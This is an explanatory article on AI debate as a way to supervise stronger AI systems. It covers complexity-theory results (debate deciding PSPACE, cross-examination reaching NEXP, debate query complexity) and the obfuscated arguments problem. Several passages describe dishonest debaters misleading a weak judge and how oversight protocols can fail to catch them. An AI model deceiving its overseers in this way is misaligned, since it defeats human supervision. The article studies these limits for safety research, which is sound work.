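# AI debate in complexity theory and the obfuscated arguments problem

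## Checking answers from a more capable system

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. Two systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the one that the judge declares the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the method and analysed it using computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources a problem takes. The paper proved that a judge with modest computing power can settle a very large class of questions this way if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can sometimes give an argument that both sides know is flawed, although neither can find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem,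 and much of the later theory consists of attempts to write debate rules that defeat it.

In practice, someone must decide whether to rely on an answer they could not have produced. This problem arose on a large scale in mathematics on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had broken an argument in one paper and a construction on which two others depended. The complexity theorist Gasarch (2026) wrote in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts.

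About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. Lean does much of the checking, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counts around 38 of 290 theorems for which the code does not state the paper's main result. It also gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean treats zero as a natural number. Checking is harder outside mathematics, where no program of this kind can certify a medical recommendation or a forecast of a law's effects.

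The general question is called robust delegation, after a 2018 essay of that name from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a principal-agent problem in which the principal creates an agent much more intelligent than itself and wants it to serve the principal's goals. In one line of work on this problem, the weaker party tries to prove facts about the stronger party's reasoning, so that it can trust decisions it could not have predicted. This approach runs into the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can already prove P. A reasoner that proves this about its own proofs for every P can therefore prove anything, including falsehoods, and the same problem arises if it tries to establish the reliability of a successor that reasons at least as powerfully. Debate requires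 less of the judge, who rules on one answer at a time without certifying anything about how the stronger system thinks, in a game where a second system of equal strength gains by exposing mistakes.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version of debate has two debaters and one judge. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reviews the question, answers and statements, then names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so the two have nothing to gain by jointly misleading the judge. A human judge can simply be told to pick the debater who said "the most useful true thing".

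Each debater picks the answer it will defend, so neither has to lie. The hope is that training teaches both to pick the correct answer, because a wrong one loses. Debates are needed only during training, and afterwards the system can just give its opening answer. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both sides to keep them evenly matched, because a much stronger debater might win with lies that its opponent cannot refute.

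"AI safety via debate" gives the example of deciding where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the debaters, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, and a judge who stopped there would choose it because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion can change with each statement, and the game ends when one debater no longer expects to change it and resigns. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because Bali was already enough to defeat Alaska.

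That last rule keeps debates short, though it would seem harsh in human conversation. The full case for a destination is an enormous tree of points, objections and replies about the beaches, the month and the price of flights. A debate follows a single path down that tree. If both debaters choose the strongest move available at every fork, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two Go masters is better from the result of a single game, even without being able to judge the moves.

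### Whether lying is harder than refuting

Debate then depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, a hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. The claim could hold for questions about holidays but not tax law, and it could fail with a more gullible judge.

A decent informal argument for it is that a liar has to defend every statement it makes, while the opponent wins by refuting one of them. Lies also need further lies to support them. The 2018 team tested this in an informal game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The players may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel and cannot lie about it. Suppose the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who is defending "dog",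 says it is a blade of grass. The honest player answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the liar now needs another explanation. The team found lying extremely difficult against players who knew the game, though they left formal trials to later work.

"AI safety via debate" reports a simpler experiment with a machine as the judge. The judge was a classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen non-blank pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two search programs that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the liar had to commit to its false digit before play, the classifier chose the true digit on 88.9% of images. When the liar didn't have to commit and could win on any wrong guess, the figure fell to 74.4%. This gap is a good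 reason to make debaters state their answers first. With four pixels, debate with commitment raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

These games favor the honest debater, however, because every revealed pixel is genuine, so the liar can mislead only by choosing which pixels to reveal, and the classifier has no prior opinions about the picture. Human judges do have prior opinions, and Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also concede that a true argument might rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Refuting a lie also requires the honest debater to find the flaw before pointing to it.

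### What a judge can decide

It is hard to prove theorems about human judges, so theorists replace the person with an algorithm of limited power and study which questions it can decide with help. The algorithm is usually limited to polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n of the question, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, is much faster. For n = 1,000, n² is a million and 2ⁿ has 302 digits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, acknowledges the objection that, by this standard, an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient and one taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps does not. Complexity theorists accept this because polynomial-time algorithms have so often been feasible in practice.

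P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. For example, checking whether one number is the product of two others is in P, since long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps.

NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a supporting document, or witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the witness is hard to find. One example is whether a mathematical statement of length n has a formal proof of at most n² symbols. An algorithm can check a given proof line by line, but finding one by brute force means searching through exponentially many strings. Gödel raised a version of this problem in a 1956 letter to von Neumann, and Aaronson traces the question of whether P equals NP back to that letter. In debate, NP corresponds to the questions a judge can decide when a single system presents its best case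 without an opponent.

In the polynomial hierarchy, debaters can answer each other. Its second level contains questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y the check H(q, x, y) succeeds?", where q is the question and H runs in polynomial time. For example, a chip designer might ask whether some circuit with fewer than k components gives the same output as the current circuit on every input. Here x is the smaller circuit and y is an input on which the two might differ. One debater proposes x, and the other looks for a y that makes the check fail. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every", and so another statement to the debate. The hierarchy consists of all the levels with a fixed number of alternations.

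PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can decide using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go on an n-by-n board with a polynomial cap on the number of moves. A computer can play out every continuation one at a time, reusing the same memory, so memory use stays polynomial while the running time becomes exponential. The number of alternations now grows with the size of the question instead of staying fixed. PSPACE is also the class of questions that debate can decide under perfect play with a polynomial-time judge.

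NEXP is like NP, except that the witness may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. The earlier example becomes a NEXP problem if it asks whether a statement of length n has a formal proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols. A polynomial-time judge could not read a proof that long in full.

### Proof by conversation

In an interactive proof, the judge questions a prover instead of checking a finished document, as it would with an NP witness. The judge, usually called the verifier in complexity theory, may use randomness to choose its questions. The prover has unlimited computing power, and the judge has no reason to trust it.

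A colour-blind judge can learn whether two pens differ in colour by questioning a prover who can see colour. The judge shows the prover one pen in each hand, hides them, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. The judge then shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If the pens are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so twenty correct answers should convince the judge that the colours differ.

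The two halves of that reasoning are called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a true claim, properly defended, is accepted. Soundness means that a false claim is rejected however the prover defends it, except perhaps with some small probability. A protocol needs both, since a judge could achieve perfect completeness just by accepting every claim, or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim. Debate adds a second prover with the opposite interest, so completeness then means that an honest debater who plays properly wins, and soundness means that a dishonest debater loses whatever it tries.

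In the complexity class MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, the prover, Merlin, sends a single message, and the judge, Arthur, checks it in polynomial time using coin tosses, with a small chance of error. For example, suppose two long algebraic formulas have some coefficients left blank, and the question is whether some choice of coefficients makes the formulas equal for all values of the variables. Merlin sends the coefficients. Multiplying out both formulas could take exponential time, so Arthur substitutes random numbers for the variables and compares the results. If the formulas differ and their degree is not too high, numbers drawn from a large enough range will almost certainly give different results.

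The classes fit inside one another:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ MA ⊆ polynomial hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXP

Mathematicians have proved that NP is smaller than NEXP, but not that P is smaller than NP, or even that P is smaller than PSPACE. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP differs from VNP, the algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96%. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% after the two companies refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long certain NP problems must take to solve.

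The theory of debate depends only on the weaker claim that P differs from PSPACE. If the two were equal, a polynomial-time judge could answer every PSPACE question without debaters.

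## Why a polynomial-time judge can decide PSPACE questions

In Irving and colleagues' theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H that reads the question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. The range of questions H can decide depends on how many statements the debaters may make.

The table below matches each number of statements with one of the classes introduced earlier. In it, ∃ ("there is") stands for a statement by Alice, and ∀ ("for every") stands for a statement by Bob. With two statements, for example, Alice needs an x that wins against every reply y. Σ₂P is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and ΣₙP is the nth.

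| Statements | The answer is yes when | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n, the same for every question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

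The last column is Irving and colleagues' own comparison. In supervised learning people have to be able to work out the right answers because they supply them, whereas in reinforcement learning from human judgement they only have to recognise a good answer.

These formulas describe who wins under perfect play. If the formula is true, Alice has an opening x₀ such that, whatever x₁ Bob replies with, she has an x₂, and so on until H outputs yes. If it is false, swapping every ∃ with ∀ and yes with no gives a true formula, which describes a winning strategy for Bob. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives both versions. So for any question, exactly one debater can force a win, and if H suits the problem, it is the honest one.

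The 2018 theorem concerns the last row of the table. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally, using a polynomial number of statements. Irving and colleagues prove this in two sentences because they take the main step, that every PSPACE question has an equivalent formula of the kind in the last row, from a textbook by Sipser. That step uses repeated halving, which is easiest to see in an example about prime numbers.

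### Counting primes by halving

There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test every number in the range. Alice claims there are seven primes. Under the protocol Irving and colleagues describe, she must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to seven. There are four primes below 8 and two from 8 to 15, so at least one of her figures must be false. Bob knows the true counts and challenges a false figure. Alice then has to split that half in the same way.

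| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 8, 1 for 9 | 9 |

After four halvings Alice has to defend the claim that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3 and Bob wins.

Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, for example by claiming five below 8. The debate would then have ended at a different number, but still with a false claim. If she had undercounted, she would have ended by denying that some prime is prime. She can win only by answering six, because she can then give true counts at every step, whichever half Bob challenges.

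For numbers of up to n bits, the range contains 2ⁿ numbers and the debate halves it n times. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite dates from 1987 and takes roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps. For 1,000-bit numbers, that is about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could carry out, whereas the judge needs a thousand additions and one primality test.

Alice can defend claims about other statistics similarly. For the average of a large data set, she gives averages for smaller and smaller subsets until a single entry is left. If the judge is human, she must also describe each subset in a way the judge understands. This is simple for ranges of whole numbers but could be awkward for a collection of photographs.

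### Halving a long computation

Debaters can split a computation's steps in half, just as they can split a range of numbers. Take a machine that starts with 3 and at each step squares its number and keeps the last two digits. In eight steps it goes through 9, 81, 61, 21, 41, 81, 61 and 21. Alice claims that it ends at 41. Asked for the number after four steps, she correctly says 21. Her error must then lie in the second half, so Bob challenges that half. She correctly gives 81 for the sixth step and 61 for the seventh, so she must now claim that a single step leads from 61 to 41. The judge squares 61, gets 3,721, and rules for Bob. If Alice had lied about the fourth step, Bob would have challenged the first half instead, because her account of it would have been false.

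Twenty halvings are enough for a simulation of a million steps, and each extra halving doubles the length a debate can cover. Irving and colleagues give the example of simulated physics, where debaters can settle the result of an exponentially long run if a description of the system at any one moment has polynomial size.

The same game proves that debate can decide every question in PSPACE. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 11*, notes for an undergraduate course, call it the Savitch game, after an earlier theorem about memory whose proof uses the same midpoints. The proof for debate starts from a machine that decides the question using polynomial memory. A configuration is a full snapshot of the machine, recording its memory contents, reading position and internal state. If a configuration takes p bits to write down, there are at most 2ᵖ configurations. The machine must finish within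 2ᵖ steps, because if it entered the same configuration twice it would repeat itself forever. Barrington and Maciel also assume that the machine clears its memory before accepting, so that there is only one accepting configuration.

Alice claims that the machine gets from its starting configuration to the accepting one within 2ᵖ steps. The game then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice names a configuration that she says is the midpoint.
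2. Bob challenges one of two claims: that the machine gets from the start to this midpoint within 2ᵖ⁻¹ steps, or that it gets from the midpoint to the end within 2ᵖ⁻¹ steps.
3. They repeat this with the claim that Bob challenged, halving the number of steps each time.
4. After p rounds, the claim covers at most one step, and the judge checks it against the machine's rules.

If Alice's original claim is true, she wins by naming true midpoints. If it is false, no midpoint can make both halves true, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can therefore always challenge a false half, until the judge is left with a false claim about one step. So Alice can force a win exactly when the machine accepts.

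Alice's statements are midpoints, and each of Bob's is a single bit that picks a half. This gives the formula in the last row of the table, "there is a midpoint such that for either half there is a midpoint…" If a configuration takes 1,000 bits, the machine could run for up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but the debate has only 1,000 rounds and Alice writes about a million bits. Doubling the memory roughly quadruples the length of the debate in bits. The original proof, by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer in *Alternation* (1981), has the same quadratic growth.

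### Why debate stops at PSPACE

The equation DEBATE = PSPACE also requires the converse, that every question debates of this kind can decide is in PSPACE. Barrington and Maciel prove this by showing how a computer can work out who would win. It tries every possible sequence of statements and runs H on each complete transcript. On Alice's turn, she has a winning position if at least one of her possible statements leads to a win for her, and the same rule applies to Bob on his turns.

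As in the Go example, the search can reuse the same memory for each transcript. A transcript has polynomial length, so polynomial memory is enough.

The argument depends on a polynomial limit on the number of turns. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) gives the example of checkers on an N-by-N board. Finding the winner would be a PSPACE problem if the rules set such a limit. They don't, and Robson proved in 1984 that without one the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time.

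A polynomial-length debate can go beyond PSPACE only under different rules. Barnes and Christiano reached NEXP by adding cross-examination, which lets one debater question a separate copy of the other that has not seen the rest of the debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*).

Both directions of the proof are decades older than AI debate. Fortnow traces them to 1972, when Meyer and Stockmeyer asked how hard it is to tell whether a logical formula has a shorter equivalent. This question, which is close to the chip designer's, led them to define the polynomial hierarchy. Chandra and colleagues later introduced alternating machines. A nondeterministic machine can branch, and it accepts if at least one branch accepts. An alternating machine also has points at which every branch must accept. In a debate, Alice chooses the branch where one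 success is enough, and Bob chooses where all must succeed. In their 1981 paper, Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines can decide in polynomial time exactly what ordinary machines can decide in polynomial memory.

Complexity theorists were also already using the word "debate". In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits the same authors with the theorem that polynomial-time debate systems decide exactly the questions in PSPACE. The new part in 2018 was using a human supervisor as the judge and trained networks as the debaters.

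### One path through the tree

The possible transcripts of a debate form a tree that branches at every statement. If the debate consists of 100 one-bit statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible transcripts, and the judge sees one. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes each debater's strategy as a smaller tree inside the full one. Alice's tree contains one statement wherever it is her turn and every possible reply wherever it is Bob's, so in this example it has 2⁵⁰ endings. Bob's tree has the same structure with the roles reversed. The two trees share exactly one path, which is the transcript the judge sees.

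If Alice has a winning strategy, H outputs yes at all 2⁵⁰ of its endings. The judge sees only one of them, but Bob helped to choose it. If H output no at any ending, a perfect opponent would have steered the debate there, so a yes at the ending the judge sees is evidence that H outputs yes at all the others.

The evidence is only as good as the players' choices. Suppose that, in the debate about primes, Bob challenges the range from 0 to 7, where Alice's count of four is correct. Alice can tell the truth from then on. The judge confirms that, say, 5 is prime, and Alice wins with a false total of seven. If Bob chose halves by tossing a coin, he would reach the one false number only once in sixteen debates. For a range of 64-bit numbers his chance would be about one in 18 quintillion. (Shamir later found a different game, which Drucker describes, in which random challenges are enough to decide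 every PSPACE question.)

An honest debater can also lose through a single mistake. If Alice correctly claims six primes but wrongly splits them into three and three, both smaller claims are false, and Bob can win even though her total is right. The judge cannot detect either failure, because in both debates the sums add up and the final check is correct, just as in a debate between perfect players.

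Even with perfect play, a debate can miss the truth if it is too short for the kind of statement debaters can make. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model in which debaters can only reveal individual features of the world, much as in the pixel games, and each may reveal N of them. If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal them all, so perfect play gives the right answer. This is no longer guaranteed when the answer depends on more than N features. For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of twenty switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. A judge who has seen nineteen of them still has to guess.

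Halving settles the question about the switches in five rounds because Alice can say whether the number is odd or even for a whole group of switches the judge has not seen, and Bob can challenge her. Short debates can cover so much because most of their claims go unchecked, but this also makes the debates very vulnerable when nobody challenges the false claims.

### The premises

The theorem makes four strong assumptions: the debaters have unlimited computing power, they play optimally, the judge makes no errors, and the steps of the computation are deterministic.

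Unlimited computing power matters because Alice has to know the true midpoint of a computation that may take 2ᵖ steps, and Bob has to know which half of her account is false. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues criticised the original framework for assuming that the honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. If the honest debater can't do this, an opponent may be able to use an obfuscated argument.

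Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will play optimally, so the behavior of nearly optimal debaters matters. They hope such debaters would be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not trying to mislead, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument". The halving games give some reason to worry, since one missed challenge can reverse the result. Whether training can find winning strategies at all is a separate, empirical question.

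The judge must be reliable because its last check decides the debate, and an error there gives the wrong winner however well both sides have played. The theorem also allows a different judge for each problem. The judge in the prime debate needs to be able to test for primes, for instance, whereas human judges' abilities are not chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity becomes the practical limit. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

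They also doubt that halving would work for every kind of argument. It works for primes because the counts for the two halves add up to the count for the whole. There may be no simple rule for combining several lines of evidence, such as a witness, a motive and a fingerprint, and the judge might not understand the correct rule even if a debater explained it.

Random steps cause a different problem. Suppose Alice claims that a simulation of 1,000 fair coin tosses came up heads every time. Heads is a possible result for any single toss, so Bob has no false step to challenge, even though the chance of the whole sequence is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Bob could object that the number of heads is implausibly high, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always a quantity like this to point to. The theorem still holds if the question specifies all the random numbers, because the simulation is then deterministic.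 However, they thought real systems probably couldn't learn the resulting protocol, particularly in chaotic environments. They left open how to design a more natural protocol, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues later gave protocols for random steps.

Irving and colleagues write that their "complexity class arguments are analogies only", and they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, the limits of debate could come from the models and our ability to train them rather than from the judge's weakness. This conclusion is reasonable and answers the objection that a weak judge could never usefully supervise a much stronger system, but it provides no assurance about any particular pair of trained debaters.

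In the theorem, only the judge runs in polynomial time. The theorem could not hold for polynomial-time debaters unless P equals PSPACE. If both honest strategies ran in polynomial time, anyone could answer the question in polynomial time by running them against each other and seeing who won. Every question that the debate could decide would then already be in P. Debate could still save the judge work on those questions, for example if the debaters used n⁵ steps on a problem and the judge needed only about n steps to decide between them.

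## How much of a debate the judge must read

In the halving games, the judge ends by checking a single number or a single step of a computation, but may read the whole transcript. Barnes and Christiano showed in 2020 that debaters can argue about a text too long for anyone to write down, if the judge can hear from separate copies of them. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the judge can leave almost all of an ordinary transcript unread.

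### Questioning separate copies

Suppose Alice claims that three meetings can all take place on Monday and Tuesday. Every pair of meetings has a participant in common, so no two can be on the same day, and her claim is false. Bob picks two meetings and asks when they are. Alice says Monday for one and Tuesday for the other. She can give this answer for any pair because she hears the question before she chooses the days.

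Cross-examination takes away that freedom because Bob can ask one copy of Alice about one meeting and another copy about a second, and neither copy knows what the other was asked. If the copies always answer the same question in the same way, their answers form a single timetable, fixed before Bob asks anything. Any timetable for three meetings over two days puts at least two on the same day, so Bob can ask about those two and show the judge the clash. If the copies answer at random instead, Bob can ask several of them the same question and show the judge that they disagree.

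With three meetings, the judge could ask for the whole timetable. Now suppose there are 2ⁿ meetings and three days, and a short program tells the judge whether any two meetings clash. For n = 1,000, nobody could write out the timetable, but naming one meeting takes only 1,000 bits, and a copy of Alice can say which day it falls on. If a timetable without clashes exists, Alice chooses one before she is copied, so her copies never contradict each other. If none exists, the copies' answers must contain a clash, and Bob, with unlimited computing power, can predict those answers and find it. Every question in NEXP can be translated in polynomial time into a timetable question of this kind, so debate with cross-examination can decide all of NEXP.

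The search through transcripts that confined ordinary debate to PSPACE no longer works. A copy of Alice must give the same answer in every transcript where it gets the same question, so the computer cannot choose the best reply for each transcript separately. Keeping the replies consistent might require storing the entire timetable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Adding cross-examination to one protocol for debaters with limited computing power is an open problem, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

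### Checking a single gate

If Alice's full story is short enough to write down, she can commit to it without any copies by writing all of it before Bob chooses what to challenge. The 2026 paper also calls this cross-examination. The judge needs to read only the part that Bob challenges.

To measure the saving, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity, or DQC, of a yes-or-no question about n-bit inputs. Both debaters know the input and take turns writing bits. The judge then reads bits of the input or the transcript one at a time, and can use what it has already read to choose where to look next. The DQC is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, under the best protocol, to guarantee that the honest debater wins. Input bits that the judge reads count towards the DQC, but the total length of the transcript doesn't.

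Suppose a debate is about whether a million switches are all on. Alice argues that they are not, and gives the number of a switch she says is off. The judge can decide by reading 21 bits, 20 for the number and one for the state of that switch. If every switch is on, any number Alice gives will lead the judge to a switch that is on, and she will lose.

Most questions have no single decisive bit like this. The general method uses a circuit, a fixed network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The last gate gives the answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the circuit has s gates, the debate goes as follows:

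1. Alice, who argues for 0, writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads the name of the gate, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if he named the last gate and Alice gave it the value 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true answer is 0, Alice writes the true values. Every gate's value then follows from its inputs and the last gate has the value 0, so Bob loses whichever gate he names. If the true answer is 1, Alice can give the last gate its true value of 1, but then Bob names that gate and wins. If she writes 0 there instead, at least one of her values is false. The first gate with a false value, in the order the circuit computes them, has correct inputs but a wrong output, so Bob names it and wins.

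Suppose a circuit computes "a or b" and "c and d", then combines the two results with AND. All four inputs are 1, so the answer is 1. To claim that the answer is 0, Alice could write 1, 1 and 0 for the three gates, and Bob would name the last gate. She could also write 1, 0 and 0. The last gate now follows from the two before it, but "c and d" has the value 0 although c and d are both 1, so Bob names that gate instead. Any values Alice writes that end in 0 will include an error at one gate or more.

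Naming one of s gates takes log s bits, where the logarithm is to base 2, and the judge reads three values. This gives the theorem

DQC ≤ log s + 3.

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates (a little over a million), the judge reads 23 bits, and doubling the circuit's size adds one more bit.

Shallow circuits allow another method, adapted from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson invented to study circuit depth. The debaters trace a path back from the last gate. At an AND gate that Alice says is 0, she points to an input that she says is also 0, and at an OR gate that Bob says is 1, he points to an input that he says is also 1. The judge follows the path to one bit of the original input, which decides the debate. For a circuit of depth d, the judge reads at most d + 1 bits. When a circuit has n² gates and depth n, the first method needs fewer bits, about 2 log n + 3. For n = 1,000, that is about 23 bits,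 compared with about 1,000 for the path method.

### Checking the judge's own work

The same method can check the judge's computation. In an ordinary debate about a PSPACE question, a circuit with polynomially many gates can carry out this computation. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names one gate. The judge then checks only that gate instead of evaluating the whole circuit.

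In an earlier example, Alice wrote about a million bits to settle a computation of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. If the circuit that judges such a transcript has ten million gates, the judge need not read more than 27 bits.

The judge must read about c log n + 3 bits for a circuit with nᶜ gates, so every question in PSPACE has a DQC of O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log n. The converse is almost true, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions with a DQC of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly.

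The "/poly" means that the computer also gets a string of advice, of polynomial length, which can depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The advice need not be computable. For example, one bit of advice for each input length n is enough to answer whether the nth computer program ever halts, although no algorithm can answer this for every n. DQC allows questions like this because its definition only requires a suitable judge to exist for each length.

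In the proof of the converse, the judge reads at most a log n bits. It chooses where to look next based only on the bits it has already seen, so over all possible debates it can look in fewer than nᵃ places. A polynomial-size table can record its next move after every sequence of bits, and this table serves as the advice.

The transcript might still be very long, so the proof also removes every round that the judge never looks at. An honest debater's later statements could depend on what the opponent wrote in one of those rounds, so the honest debater imagines that the opponent wrote a 0 there. This works because the honest strategy wins against every opponent, including one who really writes 0. At most nᵃ rounds are left, so the debate has polynomial length, and the backtracking search from the PSPACE proof can determine who wins.

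### The claim of 20 bits for a million

A judge who reads ℓ bits has one possible place to look first, two to look next, then four, and so on, for a total of 2^ℓ − 1 places. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, those places must include all n, so the judge must read more than log n bits. For a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20, because reading 19 allows only 524,287 places.

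The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". This is wrong as a general claim, because 20 is the lower bound. The number that the protocol uses depends on the size of the circuit:

| Gates in the circuit, for n = 1,000,000 | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|
| n | 23 |
| n² | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |
| n⁶ | 123 |

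The paper's remark is about right for computing whether an odd number of a million switches are on, which takes 999,999 gates. For a question whose circuit has n³ gates, the protocol uses about three times as many bits as the paper suggests. A more efficient debate might need fewer than 63 bits, but the theorem doesn't provide one. Even 123 bits is tiny compared with a transcript of 10³⁶ gate values, so the paper's main point still holds.

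Random spot checks would not much reduce the number of bits the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who uses randomness, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, must still read at least log n − 3 bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

In the earlier question of whether an odd number of switches are on, suppose Alice argues for even and Bob for odd. For any switch, there are two inputs that differ only at that switch, one with an even number on and one with an odd number. If Alice plays as she honestly would on the even input and Bob plays as he honestly would on the odd one, the resulting transcript fits both inputs, and the honest debater has played properly in each case. The judge can tell which input is the real one only by reading that switch.

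A judge that reads fewer than log n − 3 bits without tossing coins has fewer than n/8 places to look. For at least seven eighths of the switches, it is wrong about one of the two inputs, so it is wrong in at least seven sixteenths of these cases. A judge that tosses coins is in effect choosing at random among judges of this kind, all of which are wrong too often. With a million switches, a judge with coins needs at least 17 bits, and 23 are enough for a judge without coins.

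This result depends on counting the bits of the input. Condon and colleagues proved in the 1990s that a judge with O(log n) coin tosses can decide every PSPACE question after reading a fixed number of bits of the debate, however long it is. Their count leaves out the bits of the input that the judge reads. Their debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads any lie over so much of the text that a few random samples are likely to hit it. Their measure is more natural if the question is a short sentence and the debate about it is long, while DQC makes more sense if the input is itself too long to read, such as a year of server logs.

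### What DQC has to do with circuit size

Because DQC is at most log s + 3, a lower bound on DQC also gives a lower bound on circuit size. If someone proved that a question had a DQC of at least log n + 6, any circuit for it would need at least 8n gates. The paper says this would be a breakthrough for any question in P or NP, because the best lower bound known for such a question was about 5n. Almost all functions need exponentially large circuits, but it is very hard to prove that a particular one does.

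According to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026), the 5n bound applies to circuits without parity or equivalence gates. The judge in the debate can check any two-input gate just as easily, and for circuits that use all of them, the best known lower bound in February 2026 was only 3.1n. The comparison also assumes that the number of gates is a power of two. Without that assumption, Bob has to round the length of a gate's name up to a whole number of bits, and a DQC of log n + 6 then guarantees only that there are more than 4n gates, which would have beaten 3.1n but not 5n.

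The circuit bounds have since improved. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that Mishra and Santhanam raised 3.1n to 3.5n, and by early November they had reached 4n − O(log n). Eᴺᴾ is a much larger class, made up of the questions a computer can decide in exponential time using a black box for NP questions. Wu and Wang's *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) credits OpenAI with a bound for this class that grows as n√log n, faster than any constant multiple of n.

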